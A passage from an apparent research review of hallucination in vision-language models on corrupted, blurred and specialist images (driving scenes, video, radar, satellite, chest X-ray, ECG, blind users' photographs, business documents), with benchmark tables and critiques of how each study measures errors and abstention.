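| Perception | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 47.7 / 38.3 |
| Prediction | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | not tested |
| Planning | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | not tested |
| Behaviour | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 | 69.5 / 54.1 |

Corrupting the images barely changed GPT-4o's scores, evidently because the model had gained little from the clean images rather than because it was robust to corruption. It scored about as well with no image at all. People did clearly worse on the corrupted images, so the corruption had removed useful information.

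The judge's scores also depend on the quality of the explanations, so Xie and colleagues measured accuracy alone on the multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time on perception questions and 25% on behaviour questions.

| Model | Perception, clean → no image | Behaviour, clean → no image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% → 59.5% | 25.5% → 24.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% → 50.0% | 32.5% → 33.0% |
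| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% → 56.5% | 30.0% → 23.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% → 23.5% | 23.0% → 36.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% → 17.5% | 26.5% → 30.0% |

People scored 93.3% on perception and 69.5% on behaviour with clean images.

Several things help models answer without seeing the road. One is that cars mostly drive straight. Xie and colleagues took their questions from the DriveLM dataset, where 78.6% of the behaviour answers were "going straight". A model that always gave this answer would look competent on that dataset. Xie and colleagues therefore resampled the questions for DriveBench to balance the answers, so the imbalance in DriveLM cannot directly explain the DriveBench scores.

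The correct answers may still have been imbalanced. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the corruption, and its larger version scored exactly 50% on perception with or without images. This suggests that "going ahead" was the correct answer to about half of the perception questions. If so, GPT-4o's 59% was only nine points better than giving that answer every time.

The questions may also name the camera and an object's position in its picture, which a model can use to guess which way the object is moving. On the open-ended questions, the judge model gave high marks to generic advice, such as keeping a safe distance, that suits almost any scene. A model can therefore appear to answer well without seeing the scene, but if it describes how a car is moving in a black picture, it is hallucinating even when the guess is right.

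Some models scored lower without images. Qwen2-VL-72B and Phi-3 fell below random guessing on perception, which would happen if they often refused to choose an answer. Qwen2-VL-72B's score of 5.6 on prediction might have the same cause. If so, some of the lowest scores without images reflect honest refusals to guess. Xie and colleagues would need to count refusals separately to settle this.

### How the choice of questions affects DriveBench

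Xie and colleagues removed questions that needed several video frames or very subtle cues, such as a faint indicator light. They prioritized questions that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, which they took as a sign that a single image contained enough information. They also kept some questions that GPT-4o got wrong but people could answer.

The filter is meant to avoid impossible questions, but it biases the sample in two ways. It gives GPT-4o an advantage over the other models, because questions were selected partly on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. It also favours questions with obvious visual evidence, such as a large bus that usually remains recognisable in fog. Removing questions about indicator lights, which disappear in fog, makes models look less sensitive to fog than they would be on an ordinary drive.

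The filter cannot have been very strict, because GPT-4o still scored at chance on the behaviour questions. Many of them may depend on earlier frames, in which case no model could answer them reliably from one picture.

### Why models rarely mentioned the damage

Models usually answered questions about corrupted images as if nothing were wrong. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day", GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of eight points across the 15 corruptions, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20. Some answers now stated that the model could not determine an object's movement because of the camera failure.

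Accuracy fell partly because the models became more cautious. A reply that the picture is too damaged counts as wrong, although a driver would want that caution.

The models often answered correctly when Xie and colleagues asked them directly which corruption an image had. Qwen2-VL-7B identified 76.7% of the weather conditions and GPT-4o 57.2%. They were much less reliable with failed sensors, where Qwen2-VL-7B scored 22.8% and GPT-4o 44.3%. Xie and colleagues conclude that models can recognize some corruption but seldom take it into account unless prompted.

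The caution may instead come from the prompt's statement that a camera has failed, even if the model has not detected any damage in the image. Models often accept statements in a prompt, as the experiments with misleading text showed. Mentioning snow alongside a clear picture would separate the two explanations, since a model that relies on the picture should remain confident.

The ordinary DriveBench questions also did not prompt models to comment on image quality. They asked how a particular object was moving, which implied that it was visible, so a model that follows instructions closely will pick a direction. A simple remedy for a working system could be to ask about image quality first, but this would help only with the kinds of damage that the model can recognise.

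### Errors that persist in video

A camera on a car or robot may produce a few bad frames and then recover. A model that misread the scene during those frames might repeat the mistake afterwards. In a typical case described in *DIQ-H* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a blurred frame leads a model to report a blue truck instead of a red car, and the model still refers to the blue truck once the picture is clear.

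Their benchmark has more than 500 video sequences with questions asked along the way. Some sequences begin with degraded frames and end with clean ones, which tests recovery. Others become degraded at the end, or at intervals. The damage includes motion blur, the grain of a camera working in poor light, and heavy compression. Lin and colleagues report three measures:

Hallucination rate = responses that are not factually grounded ÷ all responses

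Recovery rate = early mistakes corrected by the final answer ÷ all early mistakes

Temporal consistency = answers that fit the order of events ÷ all questions about that order

| Model | Hallucination rate | Recovery rate | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 75.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 78.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.1% | 65.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3-90B | 19.8% | 63.7% | 59.4% |
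| Qwen2-VL-72B | 24.2% | 58.3% | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 27.5% | 41.2% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 31.4% | 38.9% | 29.8% |

Out of 100 early mistakes, about 22 would remain at the end for GPT-4o and about 61 for Phi-3-Vision. For LLaVA-7B, Lin and colleagues also report a hallucination rate of 16.9% without degradation, so degradation raised the rate by nearly 11 points. Most tests of noise and blur on single photographs found a smaller effect, although they used different questions and measures.

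The recovery rates do not prove that the bad frames caused the lasting errors, since a model may get a clear frame wrong because the question is hard. To measure persistence, researchers would need to show the same model the same clean ending twice, once after degraded frames and once without them. The rise from 16.9% to 27.5% does not measure persistence either, because it includes errors made while the picture was still bad.

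Persistence also depends on how a system uses the model. In *DIQ-H*, the questions form a conversation, so the model's earlier answers remain in its input. An earlier answer of "blue truck" can influence the next one, just as "a kitchen with a refrigerator" makes "knife" more likely. A system that analyses each frame separately would avoid this, but it would also lose any useful information from earlier frames.

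The comparison between models has a further problem. *DIQ-H* adjusts the severity of the damage according to the model's last answers:

severity = α × accuracy + β × hallucination rate

If α and β are both 0.5, a model with 80% accuracy and 20% hallucination gets a severity of 0.5, and so does one with 40% accuracy and 60% hallucination. With a larger α, the more accurate model gets worse pictures, and with a larger β, the model that hallucinates more does. Two models are tested at the same severity only if the differences in their accuracy and hallucination terms cancel out.

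The answers treated as correct are uncertain too. Lin and colleagues produced many of them with Qwen-VL-7B, a small model. They ran it several times with slight changes to the image and accepted an answer if the runs agreed. This removes unstable answers but not consistent errors, such as mistaking a car for a truck every time. Lin and colleagues report that the procedure improved accuracy by 15.3%, but they don't report how accurate the final answers are.

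If one label in ten were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would still appear to hallucinate in 10% of its answers, about two thirds of the rate given for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The large gap between GPT-4o and Phi-3-Vision probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of one. All the models in the table date from 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to systems in use in late 2026.

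### When the correct answer is to abstain

When damage removes the evidence from a document, driving scene or video, the correct answer changes from "54.1g" or "turning left" to "I cannot tell". A test that still uses the original answers will reward a model for guessing.

Suppose a test has 300 questions with three options each, and the images no longer show the answer. A model that guesses every time gets about 100 right, and a model that always abstains gets none. The guessing model scores higher on accuracy, even though the images support none of its answers and the abstaining model did not hallucinate.

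The tests differ greatly in what they can reveal. KIE-HVQA gives credit for leaving a character blank, so it can detect invented characters, although its combined score does not count them separately. OCR-Robust leaves out the most destructive distortion and asks only for an answer. In DriveBench, Xie and colleagues compared scores with and without pictures and found that models will answer questions about black images. The clean and corrupted scores alone would have suggested that the models were robust. The hallucination rate in DIQ-H depends on whether the scoring treats "the frame is too blurred" as a grounded response.

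If a benchmark gives credit for abstaining, a model could score well by refusing every difficult question. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) addresses this by blurring text in scientific figures in two ways. In one, the blurred text is the only source of the answer, so the truthful response is that the answer cannot be determined. In the other, the answer can still be recovered, for example because a legend's colour identifies the blurred label. GPT-4o proposes which text to blur, and people confirm or replace each choice. The two images look equally damaged, so a model can succeed at both only by working out what the figure still shows.

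*Know What You do not Know* tested three vision-language models on corrupted images and found that they estimated their own uncertainty less well as the corruption became more severe. An app that relies on such estimates to decide when to ask for a new photograph would be least reliable with the worst photographs.

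## Images from specialist domains

A model can hallucinate about a chest X-ray or radar image even when the image is sharp. If its training data included few such images, it may be unable to interpret the marks on them, and a better copy of the image would not help. Some images are both unfamiliar and poor in quality. Satellite images, for example, are often far larger than a model's input size, so they lose detail when software shrinks them.

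### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from radio echoes, so it works at night and in almost any weather. The picture can look like a dark photograph with bright spots. In an example from *SARLANG-1M* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 described a radar image of storage tanks as "a night scene" and the tanks as "bright lights", which would be reasonable if the image were a photograph. *SARLO-80* (2026) notes that some objects that are easy to describe in optical images are much harder to recognise in radar, because their appearance depends on how they scatter the signal.

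In *XLSAR-Bench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 405 radar scenes averaging 7,153 × 7,153 pixels. The table shows accuracy on the English version of their 14,250 multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options.

| Model | Kind of object | Relative position | Counting with conditions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 84.8% | 59.5% | 39.5% | 67.5% |
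| GPT-6.1-sol | 80.8% | 47.7% | 38.3% | 63.3% |
| SARChat (trained on radar) | 80.2% | 43.8% | 36.1% | 60.8% |
| InternVL3 | 64.8% | 19.6% | 30.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.4% | 32.5% | 28.4% | 47.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 22.6% | 28.8% | 24.1% | 25.0% |

Twenty experts scored between 70% and 100% on each of the seven question types. The overall scores overstate how close the best models come to the experts, because almost half the questions only require identifying a type of object.

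LLaVA-1.5 had the best English score for counting objects across a whole scene, 45.5%, but this result is misleading. LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat, a model for satellite images, probably each chose the same option nearly every time, because GeoChat got exactly the same score on the Chinese version and the two models' Chinese scores also matched exactly on two other question types. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest that the broad ranges in the answer options make rough estimates good enough.

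None of these scores is a hallucination rate. Jiang and colleagues report invented details in the models' written descriptions, such as airport facilities that GLM-5.3-flash added to one scene, but do not count them. The scores also do not separate the difficulty of radar itself from the effect of shrinking such large scenes.

*EarthMind* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of image type. Its benchmark tests models on colour images alone, radar images alone or both, and nearly all models did worse with radar alone. Adding radar to the colour images also lowered the scores of GPT-4 models. *EarthMind* suggests that the likely cause is a lack of radar images in training. However, radar images don't show colour, so training may not remove all of the loss.

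### Satellite and aerial photographs

*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination directly with RSHBench, which has 371 questions about images taken from above. Eight models wrote out their reasoning and an answer, and three judge models checked for statements that the image did not support. The table gives the share of responses with each type of error. A response can contain several types, and the last column also includes errors of logic.

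| Model | Object | Attribute | Spatial | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 26.7% | 11.3% | 47.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.9% | 29.1% | 14.3% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.4% | 31.5% | 15.4% | 49.1% |
| GLM-4.6V | 35.3% | 21.0% | 9.2% | 49.6% |
| GeoZero (specialist) | 33.4% | 34.0% | 15.9% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 35.9% | 25.9% | 12.1% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 40.7% | 28.3% | 11.3% | 56.3% |
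| Qwen3-VL-4B | 44.5% | 31.8% | 14.8% | 61.2% |

Spatial errors are the least common here, although position was among the weakest areas in several earlier tests. These figures are shares of all responses, so spatial errors may be rare only because the models say less about position.

The ranking is also odd, because Qwen3-VL-4B hallucinated most yet averaged 43% accuracy on three related benchmarks, compared with 34% for LLaVA-1.5. It may have hallucinated more because it wrote more, but Liu and colleagues do not report response lengths. The judges are not perfectly reliable either, since Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the other two in only 79% of the cases where those two agreed with each other.

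Liu and colleagues then used GeoZero's own attention to find the part of each image relevant to the question, and gave the model an enlarged crop of that part alongside the full image. The share of responses with a hallucination fell from 49.9% to 38.8% without further training. At least some of the errors therefore came from details that were hard to find or too small to read, rather than from a lack of knowledge about aerial images.

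*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), from the same research group, gives examples of the errors. One model described a swing-like structure with a triangular roof where none existed, and another gave the wrong colour for a basketball court.

For *RSHallu* (2026), Zhou, Feng and colleagues wrote or adapted 2,023 questions about colour and black-and-white images taken from above. Many of the questions have false premises, such as asking where a ship is when the image shows none. Experts marked 300 answers from each model, giving 1 point for an answer without hallucination, 0 for an obvious hallucination and 0.5 when they could not decide. The table shows average scores as percentages, with higher scores being better.

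| Model | Object existence | Attributes | Relations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 (general) | 86.6% | 51.7% | 75.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (general) | 74.3% | 57.5% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (general) | 56.0% | 48.6% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| VHM (specialist) | 75.2% | 48.5% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| LHRS-Bot-Nova (specialist) | 79.5% | 48.5% | 54.2% | 67.0% |
| GeoChat (specialist) | 41.7% | 37.5% | 48.3% | 44.2% |
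| LHRS-Bot (specialist) | 43.5% | 29.0% | 42.4% | 36.3% |

All seven models scored lowest on attributes. The relation scores are less certain, because relations make up only about a tenth of the questions, so each score is probably based on about 30 answers.

Zhou and colleagues also asked about the image as a whole, such as whether it was in colour and how fine its resolution was. mPLUG-Owl3 scored highest overall but only 16.7% on these questions, while VHM scored 91.3%. Mistaking the type of image can lead to further errors. One model, for example, said a black-and-white image was in colour and then reported ten buildings where there was farmland.

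Neither benchmark includes ordinary photographs, so neither shows whether these models hallucinate more on aerial images.

### Chest X-rays

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. They asked each model for a full report, a yes-or-no answer about one finding, and a list of possible diagnoses. They report that 62–82% of outputs contained a hallucination, but they count a missed finding as a hallucination too.

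The 153 normal X-rays give a cleaner measure of hallucination because they have no findings to miss. Any error that the automatic check detected in them must be an invented finding.

| Model | Invented or missed finding, all X-rays | Invented finding, normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% |
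| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 43.4% |

Qwen2-VL has the highest overall rate (first column), but it invented findings on normal X-rays less often than any other text-generating model. (BiomedCLIP only matches images to a fixed list of findings.) Its overall rate was high partly because it tended to answer "no" to the yes-or-no questions and so missed many findings that were present.

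Asking for possible diagnoses invites speculation, which raises these rates, but it cannot explain all of Gemini's 89.1%. Even if Gemini had invented something in every report and every list of diagnoses for a normal X-ray, it would still have had to confirm an absent finding in about 67% of its yes-or-no answers to reach that average.

Error rates on the yes-or-no questions can also mislead. LLaVA-NeXT had an error rate of only 20.9%, but the correct answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so always answering "yes" would give an error rate of 21%. Qwen2-VL had an error rate of 65.0% but wrongly confirmed only 11% of the absent findings, so a hospital that chose between the two by error rate would get the model that hallucinates far more.

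The models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity and fluid around the lungs, and most often missed rarer ones, such as fractures and collapsed lungs. The language prior could produce this pattern, which resembles the way earlier models hallucinated the most common objects in COCO.

Wang and Li also used Gemini as a judge to classify the errors of every model except GPT-5.1. The totals, which include automatic counts for GPT-5.1, were 22,560 invented findings, 13,542 missed findings, 1,888 errors of severity and 1,299 errors of location. These totals are unreliable because the judge was too strict. When people checked 210 outputs, they found no hallucination in 38, but the judge flagged 34 of those 38.

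### Comparing photographs with X-rays

*HALLUCINOGEN*, an earlier benchmark, tested the same models on everyday photographs and chest X-rays (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024, *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*). It used 3,000 pairs of a COCO photograph and an object, and 3,000 pairs of a chest X-ray and a disease. Some questions asked directly whether the object or disease was present. Others only implied that it was, for example by asking the model to locate it. The table shows accuracy for four of the 11 models.

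| Model | Photographs, direct | X-rays, direct | Photographs, implied | X-rays, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% | 50.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 88.2% | 57.2% | 59.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.3% | 60.5% | 69.1% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 84.6% | 56.3% | 66.4% | 49.6% |

With direct questions, accuracy was 15 to 31 points lower on X-rays. With implied questions, all 11 models scored close to random guessing on X-rays, including LLaVA-Med, which its developers had trained on medical images. Newer models vary in accuracy. In *HalluCXR*, GPT-5.1 averaged 74.2% over present and absent findings when asked directly, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52.7%.

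The X-ray questions differ from the photograph questions in difficulty as well as image type, so the gap in results does not isolate the effect of an unfamiliar type of image. Finding a car in a photograph takes no special training, whereas recognising pneumonia is hard even for people who know what an X-ray is. Researchers could instead compare equally difficult questions, such as whether a photograph shows a car and whether an X-ray shows a pacemaker.

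The form of the question can affect error rates more than the domain does. On the same X-rays, GPT-5.1's error rate was 29.8% for yes-or-no questions and 86.9% for full reports. This 57-point difference is larger than any gap in the table, so comparing radiology reports with POPE scores would be a poor measure of how X-rays affect hallucination.

The labels also differ. Wang and Li's came from software that extracted findings from radiologists' written reports, so they may miss findings that a radiologist saw but didn't mention. Label errors alone can create a gap in measured accuracy between the two domains. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly in both, but 2% of the photograph labels and 15% of the X-ray labels are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, its measured accuracy is 88.4% on photographs and 78.0% on X-rays.

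Experts also disagree more about some images than others. In *XLSAR-Bench*, a second reviewer agreed with 83.1% of 700 sampled items, and experts scored only 70% when counting objects across whole scenes. Jiang and colleagues also verified the labels against matching optical images where available, so an answer may be correct even though nobody could be sure of it from the radar image given to the models.

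### Whether training on the domain helps

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often raises scores in a specialist domain. After fine-tuning on radar images, LLaVA-1.5 no longer mistook the storage tanks for a night scene. *SARChat-Bench-2M* (2025) found that 16 models that do well on natural images performed poorly on radar images unless fine-tuned. The SARChat model in the *XLSAR-Bench* table has about 4 billion parameters but scored close to GPT-6.1-sol.

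Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on other scenes from their own benchmark, and its accuracy on the English questions rose from 33.7% to 74.7%. Its ability to locate objects did not improve. They measured this by the overlap between the model's box and the correct one:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

The average overlap was 0.14% before training and 0.13% afterwards, compared with 11% for GPT-6.1-sol without this training. The model may have learned to recognise objects but not to locate them in a shrunken image. It may also have learned which answers tend to be correct, as the text-only model of Asadi and colleagues did with chest X-ray questions. Testing the fine-tuned model without images would help to distinguish between these explanations.

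Specialist training does not always reduce hallucination. GeoChat and VHM both build on LLaVA, but in *RSHallu* GeoChat scored 9 points lower than LLaVA-1.5 and VHM scored 15 points higher. GeoZero hallucinated slightly more often than GPT-4o on RSHBench. GeoChat also scored close to chance on radar images, so training for one kind of image may not carry over to another.

The skill that training examples teach may matter as much as their subject. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on questions about aerial images, and half of the questions were misleading. The model's score on their benchmark, as judged by another model, rose from 70.4% to 77.3%, with the largest gains on questions about the image as a whole and about relations. But prompting the original model to check for false premises raised its score to 74.6%, achieving more than half of the improvement without teaching the model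 anything new about aerial images.

### Giving models permission to abstain

A model that lacks the knowledge to interpret an image could still avoid hallucinating by saying so. Wang and Nalisnick (2025) tested whether a prompt is enough to make models do this in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Qwen and Llama. The study appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*

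In one experiment, Wang and Nalisnick had the models sort 1,000 photographs into ten categories, such as cats and cars, while adding increasing amounts of noise to the images. Accuracy fell as the noise increased. When they told the models to answer "unknown" if an image was too ambiguous to classify, the models rejected more of the noisier images and were much more accurate on those they still classified.

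A second experiment mixed 1,800 photographs that fitted the categories with 1,200 that did not. When the prompt allowed them to reject images, the models rejected 72–99% of the misfits, and at least 96% of the images they rejected were misfits. Prompting therefore made the models almost perfectly robust in several settings with ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues got a weaker result by adding "I'm not sure" to the answer options, but in their test a caption steered the models towards a wrong answer.

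Results were less consistent for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Wang and Nalisnick asked the models to classify 1,000 real ECGs as normal or abnormal and to reject 500 pictures of random lines. The smallest Qwen2.5 model called one set of random lines a normal ECG and described its heartbeat waves, but it answered "unknown" when allowed to abstain.

Some models then rejected far too many real ECGs. GPT-4o-mini caught every picture of random lines, but only 36% of the images it rejected were random lines, which means it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real ECGs. Qwen2-7B made almost no mistakes of either kind. Llama 3.2 caught only 31% of the pictures of random lines.

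The models sorted 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape, into four categories. Accuracy fell sharply on images that the volunteers disagreed about. Letting the models answer "unknown" barely helped, because they did not single out the ambiguous galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick conclude that the models had learned too little about galaxies to recognise which ones were hard to classify.

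Part of that fall in accuracy is unavoidable. If only 55% of volunteers choose "spiral", a different answer may be reasonable even though it doesn't match the label. The failure to abstain is stronger evidence of hallucination, because a model should answer "unknown" when a galaxy is ambiguous.

### Caption diversity

Wang and Nalisnick also looked for a way to predict when abstention will work. They asked a model to describe the same image 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second program turned each description into a vector that represents its meaning, and they compared every pair:

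caption diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of captions

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when their directions differ. If three captions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their diversity is 0.2. A model should mention a cat in every caption it writes for a clear picture of one, but it might describe a cat, a dog and a rug in turn if the picture is very noisy.

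For ordinary photographs, caption diversity rose with noise, and the images that models rejected had more diverse captions than those they classified. For galaxies, caption diversity stayed flat however much the volunteers disagreed. Consistent captions can therefore mean either that an image is clear or that the model failed to detect its ambiguity.

A single diversity score cannot distinguish these two cases. A hospital could compare caption diversity between scans its radiologists agree on and scans they dispute. If the captions are no more diverse for the disputed scans, the model is unlikely to abstain when it should. This check requires several experts to review the same scans, but it does not require a correct diagnosis for each one.

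A model's stated confidence may also be unreliable. In *HalluCXR*, Qwen2-VL gave its confidence as 100% in 89% of its responses about chest X-rays, and about three quarters of those responses included an invented finding or omitted a real one.

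## Observations of systems in use

Directly measuring how often models hallucinate in deployment requires real users, real images and someone who can check the answers. The richest evidence of this kind comes from blind and low-vision people, many of whom regularly photograph their surroundings and ask an app about them. They often cannot tell whether a photograph is sharp or an answer is right.

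### Photographs by blind people

VizWiz was a service that let blind people send a photograph and a question to sighted helpers. Researchers later released these photographs and questions as a public dataset. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), crowdworkers judged that about 28% of the questions could not be answered from the photograph. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), five crowdworkers marked flaws in each photograph, such as blur, bad framing, rotation or a finger over the lens.

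Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, started with 14,398 VizWiz photographs that contained text and that people could describe. At least four of the five crowdworkers saw a flaw in 38% of the photographs, and at least four saw none in only 18%. So sharp, well-framed photographs like those in a clean benchmark are a minority of what VizWiz users send.

The researchers then selected 1,859 photographs of single household products and asked four models to describe them. A description counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety without a serious error. The researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions themselves. The table shows the share of correct descriptions, with the number of photographs in brackets.

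| Model | No flaw (729) | Blur only (143) | Bad framing only (250) | Rotation only (55) | Several flaws (670) | All flawed (1,130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.1% | 69.4% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 87.3% | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 49.7% | 55.6% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 34.5% | 27.8% | 36.1% |

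GPT-4.1 scored about 20 points lower on photographs whose only flaw was blur, whereas ordinary corruption in SHALE lowered the average model's score by less than one point. One likely reason is that a product's variety often appears in small print, which is hard to read when blurred. Another is that the GPT-4.1 study did not compare blurred and clear photographs of the same products, so the blurred ones may also show harder products.

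Some of the wrong descriptions only left out a detail such as the flavour, but others were clear hallucinations. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole strawberries in syrup, with a picture of strawberries on the label. When bad framing cut off most of the name on a pack of Sprite Zero but left the word "zero" legible, the models supplied plausible but wrong brands. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper, and the other three models called it Pepsi.

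Garg and colleagues do not count omissions and hallucinations separately, so their figures give only an upper limit on the rate of hallucination. Serious hallucinations occurred in at most 25% of GPT-4.1's descriptions of flawed photographs and at most 1.5% of its descriptions of flawless ones. The flawed set also excludes photographs that people could not make out, which a model should decline to describe.

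### Two weeks of everyday questions

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) observed ordinary use more directly. Researchers cannot collect usage data from commercial apps, so the team built its own on GPT-4o. Twenty blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks each in late 2024. They took a photograph, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions.

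The participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions. The researchers set aside 77 questions that could not be answered from the photograph and checked the answers to the other 549 against the photographs.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstained | 59 | 10.8% |
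| Ignored the question, or technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

Of the answerable questions, 22.2% received a reply with false information. Most were probably hallucinations, but some were errors about the world, such as wrong instructions for changing a printer cartridge.

Questions about text and graphics were the most common and most often received false information. Of 156 such questions, 54 received false information and 64 received a correct or incomplete answer, so nearly half of the answers the model gave (54 of 118) contained something false. The errors were often small, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. For all other questions, the share of answers with false information was 17%.

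The model rarely abstained for the right reason. Nearly half of its abstentions were on questions about text, and it made most of those because it treated the content as private. When text was unreadable, it tended to answer confidently.

This behaviour makes the 77 excluded questions important, because many of them concerned photographs that were too blurred or taken from too close. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not report how the model answered them. The hallucination rate for all 626 questions would be 19.5% if none of those answers contained a hallucination and 31.8% if all of them did.

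Hallucinations were much less common in the one-sentence descriptions, at 8.2%. An earlier diary study by the same team, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), used older captioning software, and only 32% of its 316 descriptions matched what a person would say about the scene. Matching a person's description is a stricter standard than containing no hallucination, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement.

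In a more structured test, 13 blind and low-vision people each tried six set tasks with an assistant called LifeInsight, and 63 of the 78 attempts (81%) succeeded, according to the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026). An attempt can fail for many reasons, so the other 19% is not a hallucination rate.

### How users discover errors

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they check an app's output. Most used older recognition software, but seven also used Be My AI, which runs on GPT-4. Participants relied on touch, sound and prior knowledge, asked sighted people, or tried a second app. In a familiar bar, one person noticed that Be My AI named brands the bar did not sell.

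Users noticed other errors only through their consequences. A participant in the diary study learned during boarding that the app had misread an airplane seat number. In a survey of 86 users by Garg and colleagues, one respondent became suspicious when a prescription took too long to finish, and called the pharmacy.

Each method catches only some errors. People can tell a can from a box by touch, but not canned pears from canned peaches, a mistake that one respondent reported in a household with a peach allergy. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) explores another method, comparing several outputs, with nine difficult images. However, a model can repeat the same error each time, just as captions of ambiguous galaxies stayed consistent in Wang and Nalisnick's experiments.

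More than half of the survey respondents said that they verified product descriptions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), Garg and colleagues report that 12 blind people who looked for an app's errors in their own homes found only about half of them. The app was a simple object recogniser, so the figure may not apply to vision-language models. But the participants knew to look for errors, and people in ordinary use may notice fewer.

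User ratings would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often a model hallucinates. Participants in the diary study gave one of the two lowest trust scores to 26 of 446 completed entries (6%). This figure can't be compared directly with the share of questions answered falsely, because entries and questions are different units, but a company that counted only low ratings would probably miss most of the false answers.

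Users can report only the errors they notice, so their complaints reflect how noticeable errors are as well as how common they are. In the survey, missing information was the most frequent complaint and completely invented descriptions the least frequent. Users can easily tell that "beans" is an incomplete description, but a wrong answer such as "peaches" can pass for a complete one. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), one interviewee complained that an AI assistant did not admit when it filled in parts it could not see clearly.

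The samples are self-selected. All the diary participants had used such apps before, and the survey accepted only regular users. People who had given up because of errors were absent, and those who remained had probably learned which tasks to avoid. The diary participants were also told not to base critical decisions on the app alone. These factors may lower the observed rate, but some participants deliberately tested the app's limits, which could raise it.

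### Business documents

*OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models extracted fields such as the delivery date, item number and quantity from about 1,000 documents. The documents came from real businesses, but the results come from a laboratory test, not from the logs of a working product. The study appeared in the industry track of EACL, a language-processing conference, and most of the team worked at the software company SAP.

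Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average F1 among models working from images alone, at 76.8, and a better prompt raised it to 78.9. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest, at 50.1. F1 also falls when a model leaves out a required value, so the shortfall from 100 is not a hallucination rate.

The errors in the published examples vary widely. One model reported a quantity of "1" where the document had "8.00", and the unit "Im" where it had "Pcs". Another read the product code "KL-840I" as "KL-8401". Both would count as attribute hallucinations. In a third case, a model left the delivery note number blank because the number appeared under an unexpected heading. In a fourth, the model copied the item number "002" exactly as printed, but the answer key had "2".

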